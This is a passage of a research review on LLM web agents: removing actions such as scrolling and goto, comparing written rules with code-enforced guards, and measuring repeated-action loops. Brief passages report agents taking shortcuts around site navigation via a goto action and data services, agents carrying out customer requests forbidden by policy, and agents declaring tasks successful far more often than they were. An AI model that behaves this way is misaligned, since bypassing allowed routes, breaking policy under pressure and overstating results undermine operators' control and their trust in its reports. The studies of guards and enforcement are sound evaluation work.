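In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a web agent without a scroll action. They had noticed that agents often scrolled up and down without making progress when a link needed for the task was not near the top of the page. They suspected that agents scrolled when they had no clear next step because scrolling is easy to reverse.

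They tested the agent with GPT-4 Turbo on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab. They started from the benchmark's original agent and made one group of changes at a time.

| Version, with each change added to those above | Tasks solved | Observation tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.5% | 2,210 | 6.2 |
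| Several actions removed and a few added | 25.9% | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| Scrolling removed, whole page sent as text | 31.7% | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| Page text simplified | 37.1% | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| Relevant parts of earlier pages added | 38.2% | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Planning actions added | 43.1% | 2,931 | 9.0 |

Yang and colleagues removed key presses and the action for opening web addresses before they removed scrolling, so the agent could not use Page Down instead. It also had little need to scroll, because it received the whole page at every step.

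Removing scrolling raised the success rate by 5.8 percentage points, or about 47 tasks. About 40 of these came from GitLab and the forum, while results on map tasks fell slightly. The agent received roughly twice as much text per step.

Yang and colleagues removed scrolling and sent the whole page in the same version, so either change could have contributed to the gain. The agent had scrolled only 370 times, about 3% of its actions, which suggests that the additional text produced much of the gain. But if those scrolls were concentrated in a few dozen tasks, ending the loops could also explain part of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a version that received the whole page and could still scroll.

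The result also depended on the model. On a subset of 190 tasks, the same change raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 25.8% to 30.0%, a gain of eight tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 23.2% to 24.2%, a gain of two, and did worse on GitLab and the forum. Both models are now old, so the sizes of these gains are a poor guide to what agents built on 2026 models would gain.

Yang and colleagues did not recommend banning scrolling for every agent. They point out that many shopping sites load more products only when the user scrolls, so text collected when the page opens may be incomplete. A harness can scroll to the bottom before it reads the page, but this doesn't work on endless feeds. They also expected that models could learn to scroll well with little additional training, which would reduce the text per step.

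### Agents that scroll too little

Most later developers kept the scroll action. It is standard in the current tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Browser Use, and in H Company's default mode.

*Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to the opposite problem on phones from the one Yang and colleagues saw. It tested seven agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4, by giving them a screenshot and a description of something to find in a phone app. The agent had to swipe to reveal the target in 192 cases, and the target was already visible in 26. The agents chose the right next action in 90.1% of the visible cases but only 42.9% of the swipe cases. In 47.8% of the swipe cases, they clicked something on the screen instead of swiping.

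Horizontal swipes were especially difficult. The agents got 25.3% of them right, compared with 57.4% of vertical ones.

Hu and colleagues then trained a separate model to mark the parts of the screen that can scroll. They added these marks to the agents' screenshots and a hint to the prompt. Across nine agents, the average completion rate on tasks that required swiping rose from 64.8% to 82.7%. Removing the scroll action instead would have made these tasks harder or impossible, unless the harness could supply the hidden content another way.

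### Removing direct navigation in WebFovea

WebFovea, the web agent that Han described in October 2026, applies the same method to a different action. It came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, where agents had to find facts on live websites using each site's own menus, filters and charts. It scored 57.0 out of 100, up from 31.0 for Han's first entry a few days earlier. All four entries used Claude Opus 4.6.

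The agent works mainly from screenshots and clicks by pixel coordinate. Much of Han's work went into making the browser carry out the model's actions correctly. In early runs, every click landed at three-quarters of the intended coordinates because the service that ran the model had shrunk the screenshots and the harness did not correct for this. Han fixed the coordinates and added actions for drop-down menus, text boxes and other elements that ordinary clicks handled badly. Each task was limited to 80 steps and 30 minutes.

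An early version also had an action called goto, which opened any web address. In the run on 70 development tasks where shortcuts produced 58% of the correct answers, the agent used goto 692 times, about ten per task. It queried data services in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21.

Han responded by limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions, with none for opening an address, running JavaScript or sending its own requests to a server. If the agent calls goto, the executor rejects the call with an explanation. The executor also blocks browser shortcuts such as Ctrl+L, which moves the cursor to the address bar. Otherwise, the agent might have been able to type an address there and reach the same pages.

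A list of approved domains would have been a weaker remedy because it would have blocked visits to search engines but not requests to a data service on the website's own domain. However, the closed action set does not stop an agent from leaving the site through an ordinary link, so Han covered that case with a written rule.

The competition's organisers deducted no points from the final entry for rule violations. But without goto, the agent could not solve tasks whose answers can be reached only by typing an address. These tasks are among the six failures, out of 100 public tasks, that Han attributes to how the site or task worked.

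It is unclear how removing goto affected accuracy. In one comparison on 24 tasks, an older version with goto solved 8, and a newer version without it solved 20. But the newer version also had the corrected coordinates, and Han attributes most of the gain to them. The first competition entry already had the closed action set, so no official score exists for an agent with goto.

Han did not compare two otherwise identical versions of the agent, one with goto removed and one with goto available but forbidden in the prompt, so nobody knows how many of the 692 calls a written ban would have prevented.

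## The same rule tested as text and as an enforced constraint

To find out what enforcement adds, researchers have to give the same agent the same rule both as text and as an enforced constraint. Neither Han nor Yang and colleagues made this comparison when they removed actions. Zhao and colleagues published one in November 2026, using agents that act by typing text commands.

### How the comparison worked

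Zhao and colleagues collected failed and successful attempts by the agent. In one condition, the agent's prompt included written lessons drawn from these attempts. In another, a model used the attempts to fill in a form. It picked one of six types of rule, set the parameters and wrote a message for the agent to read whenever the rule blocked an action. A fixed program compiled the form into a guard, and a replay of logged attempts screened out guards that blocked too many useful actions. A third condition had no added rule. All three conditions used DeepSeek-V4-flash, the same test tasks and the same limit on actions.

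The comparison used two environments. One of them, ScienceWorld, simulates school science experiments. In tasks that involve a thermometer, the agent has to use the "focus" command on the thermometer first and then on the object under test. The wrong order can immediately end the episode (one attempt at a task). The guard therefore sets G(h, a) = 0 if action a focuses on the object and the history h contains no earlier focus on the thermometer. The test had 60 episodes, two for each of 30 task types.

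WebShop simulates a shopping site, where the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a description. In the 100-episode test, the rules banned immediately repeating an action on an unchanged page, alternating between two actions, and taking any action whose effect had already occurred, such as choosing a colour the agent had already chosen. They required the agent to choose a different action, but not to make a new plan.

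### Violations

The agent broke the ScienceWorld ordering rule in 70% of episodes with no added rule, 70% with the rule as text and 0% with the guard. On WebShop, it broke the repetition rules in 40% of episodes with no added rule, 39% with the rules as text and 1% with the guard.

Zhao and colleagues counted violations by running the same guard over the finished episodes. The guard had already blocked everything it recognised as a violation, so it would find almost nothing, and the near-zero rates mainly confirm that the software worked.

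The results also depend on which rules the count includes. Under all the ScienceWorld rules, the guarded agent had 78 violations, all of them repeated "look around" commands. Zhao and colleagues left these out because the rule against such repetition was the same in every condition. In a separate test of the method's components, the full method had violations in 16.7% of ScienceWorld episodes, possibly because that count covered more rules.

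The comparison between text and no added rule doesn't have this problem, because nothing blocked the agent's actions in either condition. But the samples are small. On WebShop, if the two sets of episodes were independent, the one-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. On ScienceWorld, the published action counts for the agent with no added rule cover only 20 episodes. If the 70% violation rate comes from the same episodes, it represents 14 of them. The written rule could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

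### Scores

The task scores are more informative, because they measure progress on the task and not the guard's own decisions. Both environments give partial credit, up to 100 points. Zhao and colleagues tested three models on ScienceWorld:

| Model | No added rule | Guard | Rule as text | Guard minus text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.45 | 54.60 | 44.30 | +10.30 (1.15 to 19.83) |
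| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.72 | 54.35 | 40.60 | +13.75 (6.43 to 21.92) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.77 | 36.73 | 30.90 | +5.83 (−0.77 to 12.93) |

With DeepSeek-V4-flash, the guard raised the score by 10.15 points compared with having no rule, while the written rule lowered it by 0.15. With the other two models, part of the guard's lead over the written rule arose because the written rule lowered the score. Qwen3-8B gained only about 2 points from the guard but lost about 4 from the written rule. Its interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish a benefit for that model.

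On WebShop, the guard raised DeepSeek-V4-flash's score by 8.01 points, while the written lessons raised it by 0.08. But the harness put the written lessons at a disadvantage, because after three uses it kept a lesson only if the agent had succeeded in at least half of the episodes that used it. The agent succeeded in only 22% of episodes overall, so this rule removed most lessons whether or not they helped. When Zhao and colleagues kept the initial lessons throughout, the gain from text rose to 3.3 points, reducing the guard's lead to about 5 points. The intervals for both gains from text include zero.

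The agent with no added rule could also write lessons from its own failures during the test, so its prompt may already have contained similar advice. In that case, adding the rule as text would make less difference.

On ScienceWorld, the guard probably raised scores by keeping episodes going. Without it, the agent often ended an episode within a step or two of a focus error and took 220 actions across 20 episodes, compared with 625 for the guarded agent. On WebShop, preventing repetition may leave the agent more of its 15 steps to find the product.

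Besides the rule itself, the guarded agent also had the advantage of a message and up to two retries after each blocked action, which gave it more chances to reconsider that step.

### Telling the agent at the right moment

Zhao and colleagues partly separated the effect of a message from the effect of blocking an action in a test with GPT-4.1-mini, using 60 ScienceWorld episodes per setting. A rule in the prompt from the start left violations largely unchanged. A message at the moment of the violation raised the score by 5.65 points compared with no rule, although some violations remained. Masking, which blocks the action, reduced violations to zero, and combining it with the message produced the largest gain, 8.63 points.

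The message alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. When the rule was in the prompt from the start, the same model scored about 5 points lower. One plausible reason is that the guard had already identified the mistake, so the model did not have to work out when the rule applied. A developer cannot get this benefit from a standing instruction, because code has to detect the violation before sending the message.

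The additional 3 points from masking are hard to interpret because ScienceWorld scores vary considerably between runs. When Zhao and colleagues compared automatically written guards with handwritten ones three times, the difference ranged from +6.8 to −3.4 points. Masking has a clearer advantage when a single violation does lasting damage, because an agent that only receives a message can still commit the violation.

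### Why agents ignored the message

The agent often failed to comply even when it was shown the exact rule it had just tried to break. Zhao and colleagues counted how often it complied within two retries after reading the rule. On ScienceWorld, it did so after 60 of 171 blocked actions (35%), and on WebShop after 52 of 59 (88%). With handwritten guards, the rates were 33% and 85%, so poor wording by the model that wrote the messages probably wasn't the main cause of the failures.

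Zhao and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap", meaning an agent can have a rule in its prompt and still not follow it. The term describes the result but does not explain why the two environments differ so much.

The rules may differ in how easy they are to obey. On WebShop, an agent that cannot repeat a click can comply by doing almost anything else. The ScienceWorld ordering rule calls for a particular action, focusing on the thermometer, and an agent that has not found the thermometer may not know how to do that. Other ScienceWorld guards require the agent to replace a vague name such as "the substance" with the specific one. An agent could understand a guard's message and still lack the information to act on it.

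On ScienceWorld, the agent did not seem to ignore all feedback, since without the guard it recovered from 89% of errors in which the harness could not interpret a command or match it to an object. Zhao and colleagues caution that this figure is not directly comparable with compliance after a block. The compliance rates also count blocked actions, not episodes, so a few episodes in which the agent got stuck could account for many of the failures.

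If so, Anthropic's advice to write specific error messages matters most when the agent has no obvious alternative. Zhao and colleagues did not compare messages that name a possible next action with messages that only forbid an action.

### Rules about order in customer service

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested enforcement on more capable models than Zhao and colleagues used. Their system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions. For example, a customer service agent must identify the user before it opens an order. In simplified form, the rule is

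∀t [ callₜ = open(order) ⇒ ∃t′ < t : callₜ′ = identify(user) ∧ user = owner(order) ].

In words, whenever the agent opens an order, it must already have identified the user who owns that order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether the recorded calls can still be part of a sequence that obeys the rules. If they cannot, Agent-C rejects the new call. It can then have an open-weight model regenerate the call from its start, but it has to send a new request if the model is available only through a vendor's service.

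The method of correction affects success as well as cost. An agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when corrections were made by going back within the reply, and 36.5% when they were made through new requests. It followed the policy every time with both methods.

Agent-C is better at preventing actions than at making the agent take them. It can stop the agent from opening an order too early. If a rule requires a later action and the agent tries to finish without taking it, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. Agent-C would have the same problem with a rule that requires replanning.

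Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with an unguarded agent on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. They note that the unguarded agent had a refund policy in its system prompt but broke it, so the test appears to compare written rules alone with written rules plus enforcement. With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every task.

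| Model and tasks | Followed policy, no guard | Completed under policy, no guard | Completed under policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

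As with Zhao and colleagues' guard, Agent-C's perfect compliance is not very informative, because Kamath and colleagues measured it against the same policy that Agent-C enforced. Completion under policy, a measure like the one Levy and colleagues used, is more useful, but enforcement can raise it by removing violations even if the agent completes no more tasks.

The stronger models gained much less. On retail tasks, Agent-C added 28 percentage points for Qwen3-32B but only 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On airline tasks, it made 15 more of Sonnet 4.5's 50 attempts comply with the policy, but the number of completed tasks rose by less than one on average.

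Enforcement made a larger difference when the customer tried to get the agent to break a rule. In 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request 29% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm may find this more important than the small gains in completed tasks.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the model examine the problem and choose a corrective action. In a browser, a click might trigger a rule that checks whether the button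 places an order and, if so, asks for confirmation.

Handwritten rules were tested on three kinds of agent. The first wrote code in response to risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, or 79%. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, consistent with the reported figure of more than 90%. Human reviewers then allowed 58 of the flagged programs to run because the code appeared harmless.

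The second agent carried out household tasks with a robotic arm. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it completed none, but its success on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stopped the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. The third agent drove a simulated car and obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Checking a rule took only a few milliseconds.

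OpenAI's o1 model could also write the rules, though less reliably. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its household rules banned pouring altogether, so the agent could not water a plant.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun compared agents with and without enforcement but never put the same rules in the prompt, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement a written instruction would have achieved. Later tests of AgentSpec gave mixed results. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues found that AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks under policy than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), although it allowed violations in about a fifth of them. AgentSpec did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks.

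### What to expect from other models

A guard can help only if the agent tries to break the rule. Let v be the share of episodes in which it does, and d the average number of points gained by blocking the violation in those episodes. If the guard never blocks a useful action, the average gain across all episodes is v × d. On WebShop, a gain of 8 points with v at 40% implies a d of about 20. At the same d, a model that attempted violations in 3% of episodes would gain only 0.6 points.

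Attempt rates vary widely between models. On airline tasks, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* found violations its rules could catch in 3% of episodes for Qwen3.5-9B, but in 24% for both GPT-4.1-mini and the much larger Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3.6-35B, the rate was 3.5%, and enforcement brought no measurable benefit on a subset of tasks. The agent wrongly changed bookings in 6 of 96 episodes without enforcement and 8 of 96 with it. GPT-4.1-mini is one of the three models Zhao and colleagues used, so the gains they found may not carry over to models that rarely break the rule.

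Gains can also be large when researchers choose tasks on which the agent often goes wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to compile written policies into guards, cites a system called FORGE that raised the success rate from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small Python checks could raise task success on a benchmark that scores the final state and does not itself stop agents from breaking policy. Blocking a forbidden change that would spoil the final state can allow the agent to complete the task successfully.

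Written rules can work better than they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding policies to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, although the models could not see some of the facts they needed to apply the policies. With the policies in the prompt, the violation rate ranged from 25% to 85%, depending on the model. A developer should therefore test a written rule on the model that will run the agent before concluding that the rule is useless or sufficient.

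### The closest test with newer models

No published experiment appears to have compared a rule written as text with the same rule enforced in code for a browser agent on live websites, or for the strongest models of late 2026. In the closest test with newer models, *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), agents translated a physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it, with a limit of 30 model calls per phase.

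In eight runs, the researchers' own software, CodeScribe, enforced the call limit along with other rules, including a check for repeated tool calls. No phase exceeded the limit in those runs. In three other runs, Anthropic's Claude Code ran a similar loop with the rules only in the prompt. Its writing phases frequently exceeded the limit, and one reached 67 calls.

With enforcement, each translated file cost less for Claude Opus 5 ($0.95 to $1.07, compared with $1.18 to $1.88 without it) but more for Claude Sonnet 5 (about $2, compared with $1.12). Only one run tested Sonnet 5 without enforcement, and every Sonnet 5 run translated just three files. Dhruv and colleagues attribute some of Sonnet 5's extra work to CodeScribe rejecting its commands.

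The paper concludes that predictable runs require enforcement. The evidence supports this for the limit on calls, since a counter in the software can stop a phase whatever the model does. The difference in cost is harder to attribute to enforcement because Claude Code and CodeScribe are different programs that manage context differently. Claude Code's agents also had unrestricted access to the command line, and one of the Opus 5 runs without enforcement benefited from notes saved during an earlier run.

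## How often web agents repeat actions, and why

Without a guard, the shopping agent that Zhao and colleagues tested broke their rules against repetition in about 40% of episodes. In other studies, the share of runs with repeated actions ranges from 12% to 97%, and much of this spread arises because researchers counted different things as repetition.

### Four kinds of repetition

Suppose the agent on the pricing page has to switch the prices from monthly to annual, and the switch does not respond to clicks.

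| Step | Action | Did the page change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Scroll down 300 pixels, three times | Yes, each time |
| 4–5 | Click the switch at (700, 420), twice | No |
| 6 | Click at (702, 421) | No |
| 7 | Click at (698, 419) | No |
| 8 | Click the "Plans" link | Yes |
| 9 | Go back | Yes |
| 10 | Click the "Plans" link | Yes |
| 11 | Go back | Yes |

Let aₜ be the action at step t, and oₜ the page just before it. Four definitions of repetition pick out different steps.

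| Kind | Definition | Steps counted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | aₜ = aₜ₋₁ (same type of action, same arguments) | 2, 3, 5 |
| Repetition with no page change | aₜ = aₜ₋₁ and oₜ = oₜ₋₁ | 5 |
| Alternating cycle | aₜ = aₜ₋₂ but aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁ | 10, 11 |
| Run of small variations | Same type of action, nearly the same arguments | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |

A count of exact repetitions includes two useful scrolls but only one of the three wasted clicks on the switch. Requiring an unchanged page removes the scrolls, but it still misses the clicks at slightly different coordinates. It also misses the cycle between the two pages, because the page changes every time.

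Agents sometimes need to repeat actions other than scrolling. Reading a long table can take a dozen clicks on "Next", and ordering five of an item may take four clicks on the plus button. An agent that waits twice for a slow page repeats an action on an unchanged page, but a person might do the same. Conversely, a rotating advertisement can make the page look different after a click that did nothing.

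### Exact repetition on working and altered websites

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, counted exact repetitions of actions by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents attempted 149 tasks of up to 100 steps each on ten websites built for the experiment, such as a shop, a calendar and an email service. The researchers then altered the sites in six ways and ran the same tasks again. The table covers the unmodified sites and four of the alterations, and its step counts are averages across the eight models.

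| Condition | Runs with an exact repetition | Longest run of identical actions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sites | 58.4% | 54 | 62 |
| Distorted layout | 72.5% | 44 | 64 |
| Actions fail at random | 83.2% | 28 | 67 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with instructions on the page | 96.6% | 65 | 87 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, without instructions | 96.0% | 92 | 91 |

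A run counts if it contains even one action identical to the previous one, so the second scroll in the example above would be enough. The 58.4% is therefore not the share of runs in which an agent got stuck. Bai and colleagues do not report repetition rates by model.

When actions fail at random, repeating them is usually correct. Each action had a 35% chance of failing, so a second try would normally work. Graduate students doing the same tasks averaged 10.3 steps in this condition and 7.0 on the unmodified sites, about the increase expected from simple retries. But five independent failures in a row have only about a 0.5% chance of happening, so random failure cannot explain a run of 28 repeated actions.

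Exact repetition also seems to account for little of the agents' wasted effort. The agents took nearly nine times as many steps as the students, but Bai and colleagues counted only 1,599 repeated actions on the unmodified sites, or about 2% of the agents' actions if that total covers all 1,192 runs. With unexplained double clicks included, the share was only about 4.5%.

Repeated actions with small variations may account for part of the difference. The agents' prompt included the rule "If an action fails, try an alternative selector or adjust coordinates." A selector is a short piece of text that identifies an element on the page. An agent following this rule could click the same button repeatedly using different selectors, and the count of exact repetitions would not include those clicks. None of them would work if the button needed a double click.

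### Stricter counts

*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used narrower definitions. It examined 100 runs of BrowserForge-4B, a small model trained by the team to operate websites from screenshots. The tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, and the agent had 30 steps for each. In 29% of runs, the agent clicked the same coordinates at least four times with no change to the page. In another 22%, it used the back action at least three times, and 20% ended in five or more consecutive scrolls.

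Tang and colleagues describe all three patterns, which cover 71% of runs, as unproductive repetition. The evidence is strongest for the repeated clicks, because they count only if the page doesn't change. Going back three times could be a reasonable way to compare search results, and an agent that runs out of steps in the middle of a long page may still be reading it. Each run also counts in only one category, so a run with both a click loop and a long series of scrolls appears once.

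The sample may not represent the model's usual behaviour. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended cleanly, but the model solved 33% of the benchmark's 300 tasks. Either the sample had more failures than usual, or the automated judge marked some runs as solved that Tang and colleagues classified as loops.

Government AI safety institutes from several countries measured repetition in two unnamed models that used command-line tools to solve cybersecurity exercises (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Model F made the same tool call with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of attempts, and Model E did so in 28.9%.

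This definition would flag the three useful scrolls on the pricing page. In one of the report's examples, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which might have been a sensible way to cross a text-based maze.

Model E repeated itself more often than Model F but also solved more of the exercises. Model F may have repeated itself less partly because it gave up more easily. Under the standard prompt, it abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. An agent that quits early has less time to get into a loop, so a low repetition rate doesn't necessarily indicate better judgement.

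### A "repetitiveness rate" that rises as repetition falls

The studies above report the share of runs with repetition. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, instead measured the share of actions that repeat the previous one. They then subtracted it from 1 so that a higher score would mean better performance:

R = 1 − (1/T) Σ (rₜ / nₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks, rₜ is the number of repetitive actions in task t, and nₜ is the total number of actions in it. A "repetitiveness rate" of 79% therefore means that, on average, 21% of actions were repetitive.

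Two agents, both using GPT-4o-mini, attempted the 812 WebArena tasks. The first chose one action at a time, and 21% of its actions were repetitive. The rate was 19% for the second, which wrote a complete plan before starting and received that plan again at every step.

The software stopped a run when the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same page, so these figures exclude anything that would have followed. They may also be too high. Under Shahnovsky and Dror's written definition, two identical clicks in a row count as one repetition, because only the second click matches the action before it, but their worked example counts both. If the scoring followed the example, a count using the definition could be as low as half the reported one.

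### Starting the agent inside a loop

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) placed models in the middle of existing loops to test how likely an agent is to stop repeating itself once it has started, which none of these rates measures.

The researchers first ran agents on WebArena and searched the logs for repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent had caused the repetition and that the website was working properly. They then gave each model under test the history up to the third or sixth repetition and asked for the next action. This put every model in the same situations, whether or not it would have reached them itself.

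In one history, the agent was looking for an order from April 2023. It had clicked link number 1492 three times, although the page had no such link. Its stated reason for the click alternated between going to page 2 and going back to page 1.

Another model, o4-mini, scored each response. A response received 0 if the tested model repeated the action with no sign of noticing, 1 if it did something else without mentioning the repetition, and 2 if it recognised the repetition and changed course. The last column below is calculated from the published average scores, and the table omits two DeepSeek models with incomplete results.

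| Model | Repeated the action again | Recognised the repetition and changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 38% |

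Small differences in this table mean little because o4-mini's scores agreed with human scores about 76% of the time in a check of 160 responses from across the benchmark.

The scoring also has no clear category for a model that recognises the repetition but repeats the action anyway, as Han's agent did after acknowledging notes that nothing had changed. The test ends after one action, so it doesn't measure whether a model that changes course makes progress. The model could leave one loop and enter another two steps later.

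### Failing to notice that nothing changed

Tang and colleagues attribute the click loops to perception. In their account, the agent clicks the wrong spot, fails to detect that the page is unchanged, and clicks again. Their prompt supplies the current screenshot at each step, but if the model received no earlier screenshot, it had nothing to compare the current one with.

Other evidence suggests that agents misjudge the results of their actions. When Bai and colleagues required double clicks instead of single clicks, agents declared success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it. In the version without instructions, a single click selected the item but did not open it, so an agent may have taken the highlight to mean that the click had worked.

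But better information does not always end a loop. The agents in that experiment received the two previous screenshots, the page's code and a full record of their actions and outcomes, yet nearly all their runs with double clicks contained repetitions. Han's notes about unchanged pages did not stop the repetition either. Agents may start some loops because they fail to notice what happened, but that cannot be the only reason the loops continue.

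### Clicks that miss and commands that fail

Some loops begin with a sensible action that the harness carries out incorrectly. Because of an early coordinate error in WebFovea, for example, the harness clicked at (600, 450) when the model correctly chose a button at (800, 600). If nothing was there, the next screenshot showed the same page, so it was reasonable for the model to click the button again.

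After Han corrected the coordinates, the share of tasks that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. Han made other changes to the agent, so the correction may not explain the whole drop. A written rule such as "make a new plan if you repeat an action" would have helped little, because any plan that involved clicking would still have used the wrong coordinates.

Shahnovsky and Dror found related failures in their logs. Their agents sometimes chose the right element, but the action did not run, and the logs did not record why. Sometimes one or two retries were enough, but in other cases the agent repeated the action until the software stopped the run. Formatting errors also prevented actions from running. In one example, the agent wrote "scroll [direction=down]" where the harness accepted only "scroll [down]", so the page did not scroll.

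An agent can even get stuck while trying to stop. Seah and colleagues quote one that said it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and then called the tool for giving up. On the next turn, it said the same thing and made the same call. They present this as stagnant reasoning, but if the system was in fact not responding, the harness was at least partly responsible.

Of these studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues describes checking by hand that a malfunctioning environment had not caused the repetition. The other rates may therefore include loops that better reasoning by the model would not have prevented. A developer can look for such cases by recording which element each click hits and comparing it with the one the model named.

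### Copying earlier repetitions

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive. If the history contains the same click five times, a sixth may become more likely, much as the stray control tokens in Han's logs kept recurring.

The results from MIRAGE-Bench are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. To isolate the effect of the history, researchers would have to show a model the same page and task with different numbers of earlier repetitions. Zhang and colleagues collected histories with three and six repetitions, but their main results combine the two.

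The length of some loops suggests that the chance of repeating an action is not constant. The highest chance in the table is 59%. If it stayed at 59% at each step, only about one loop in 40 would grow from three repetitions to ten (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025), and a run of 92 would practically never occur. In some situations, the chance must therefore be close to 100%.

The probability that an agent repeats an action could approach 100% because each repetition makes the next more likely, or it could be that high from the start. If a click changes nothing and the harness sends only the last few steps, the model soon receives almost the same input each time and will probably produce the same output. Randomness in the choice of words does not reliably prevent this. Shahnovsky and Dror used a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable variation, and about a fifth of their agents' actions were still repetitive.

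### Having no better idea

An agent may also notice that an action has failed but repeat it because it cannot think of a better one. Seah and colleagues found more repetition in difficult exercises than in easy ones, which fits this explanation. *COCOABENCH* (CocoaBench team, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on tasks that combine web searches, images and code, and its analysis of failed runs also fits. GPT-5.4 solved 36.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.8% for Kimi K2.5, and Kimi K2.5 was more likely to get stuck making the same call when a tool returned something unexpected. However, a stronger model might also be better at noticing failures, so the comparison does not show whether Kimi K2.5 missed the failures or could not think of a better action.

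Seah and colleagues also measured whether the agents' reasoning repeated. They compared the words in consecutive reasoning steps and counted a step as stagnant if the two steps shared more than 75% of their combined vocabulary. This happened in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's.

Repeated reasoning and repeated actions did not always go together. Model E's reasoning stagnated in nearly twice as many attempts as its actions did, so it must often have restated the same idea while changing the command. Model F repeated actions in 12.4% of attempts, more often than it repeated reasoning. It must sometimes have given differently worded reasons for the same action, as the agent looking for the order did. Those reasons may not have been different ideas, though, because the measure does not distinguish a new plan from a paraphrase.

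Making an agent's output more varied does not necessarily improve its choice of actions. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it tried about 142% more distinct commands, but its average score fell by about 39%. Shahnovsky and Dror's agent with a full plan repeated itself almost as often as the one without a plan. It wrote the plan before it had seen most of the pages, so the plan may not have contained anything useful for when an action failed.

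In one of Bai and colleagues' conditions, the website included instructions to double-click. Agents passed 31.3% of the checkpoints in their tasks, compared with 26.2% without the instructions and 54.3% on the unmodified sites. The share of runs with repetitions hardly changed. Some agents may have overlooked the instructions or failed to apply them. Others may have tried to double-click by sending two separate clicks, which would count as a repetition even though the agent had understood what to do.

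### Whether newer models repeat less

No one appears to have published a repetition rate for a web agent built on a model released in the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest agents get stuck less often. The older figures cannot be combined into a trend because the studies used different tasks, step limits and definitions.

MIRAGE-Bench allows a few comparisons between successive models, all from 2025 or earlier. The chance of repeating the action again fell from 59% to 44% between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, hardly changed between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose from 23% to 33% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may well repeat actions less, but a higher benchmark score is not enough to show it. Researchers could find out by giving these models the same frozen histories, which Zhang and colleagues have published.

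## Detecting repetition and requiring a new plan

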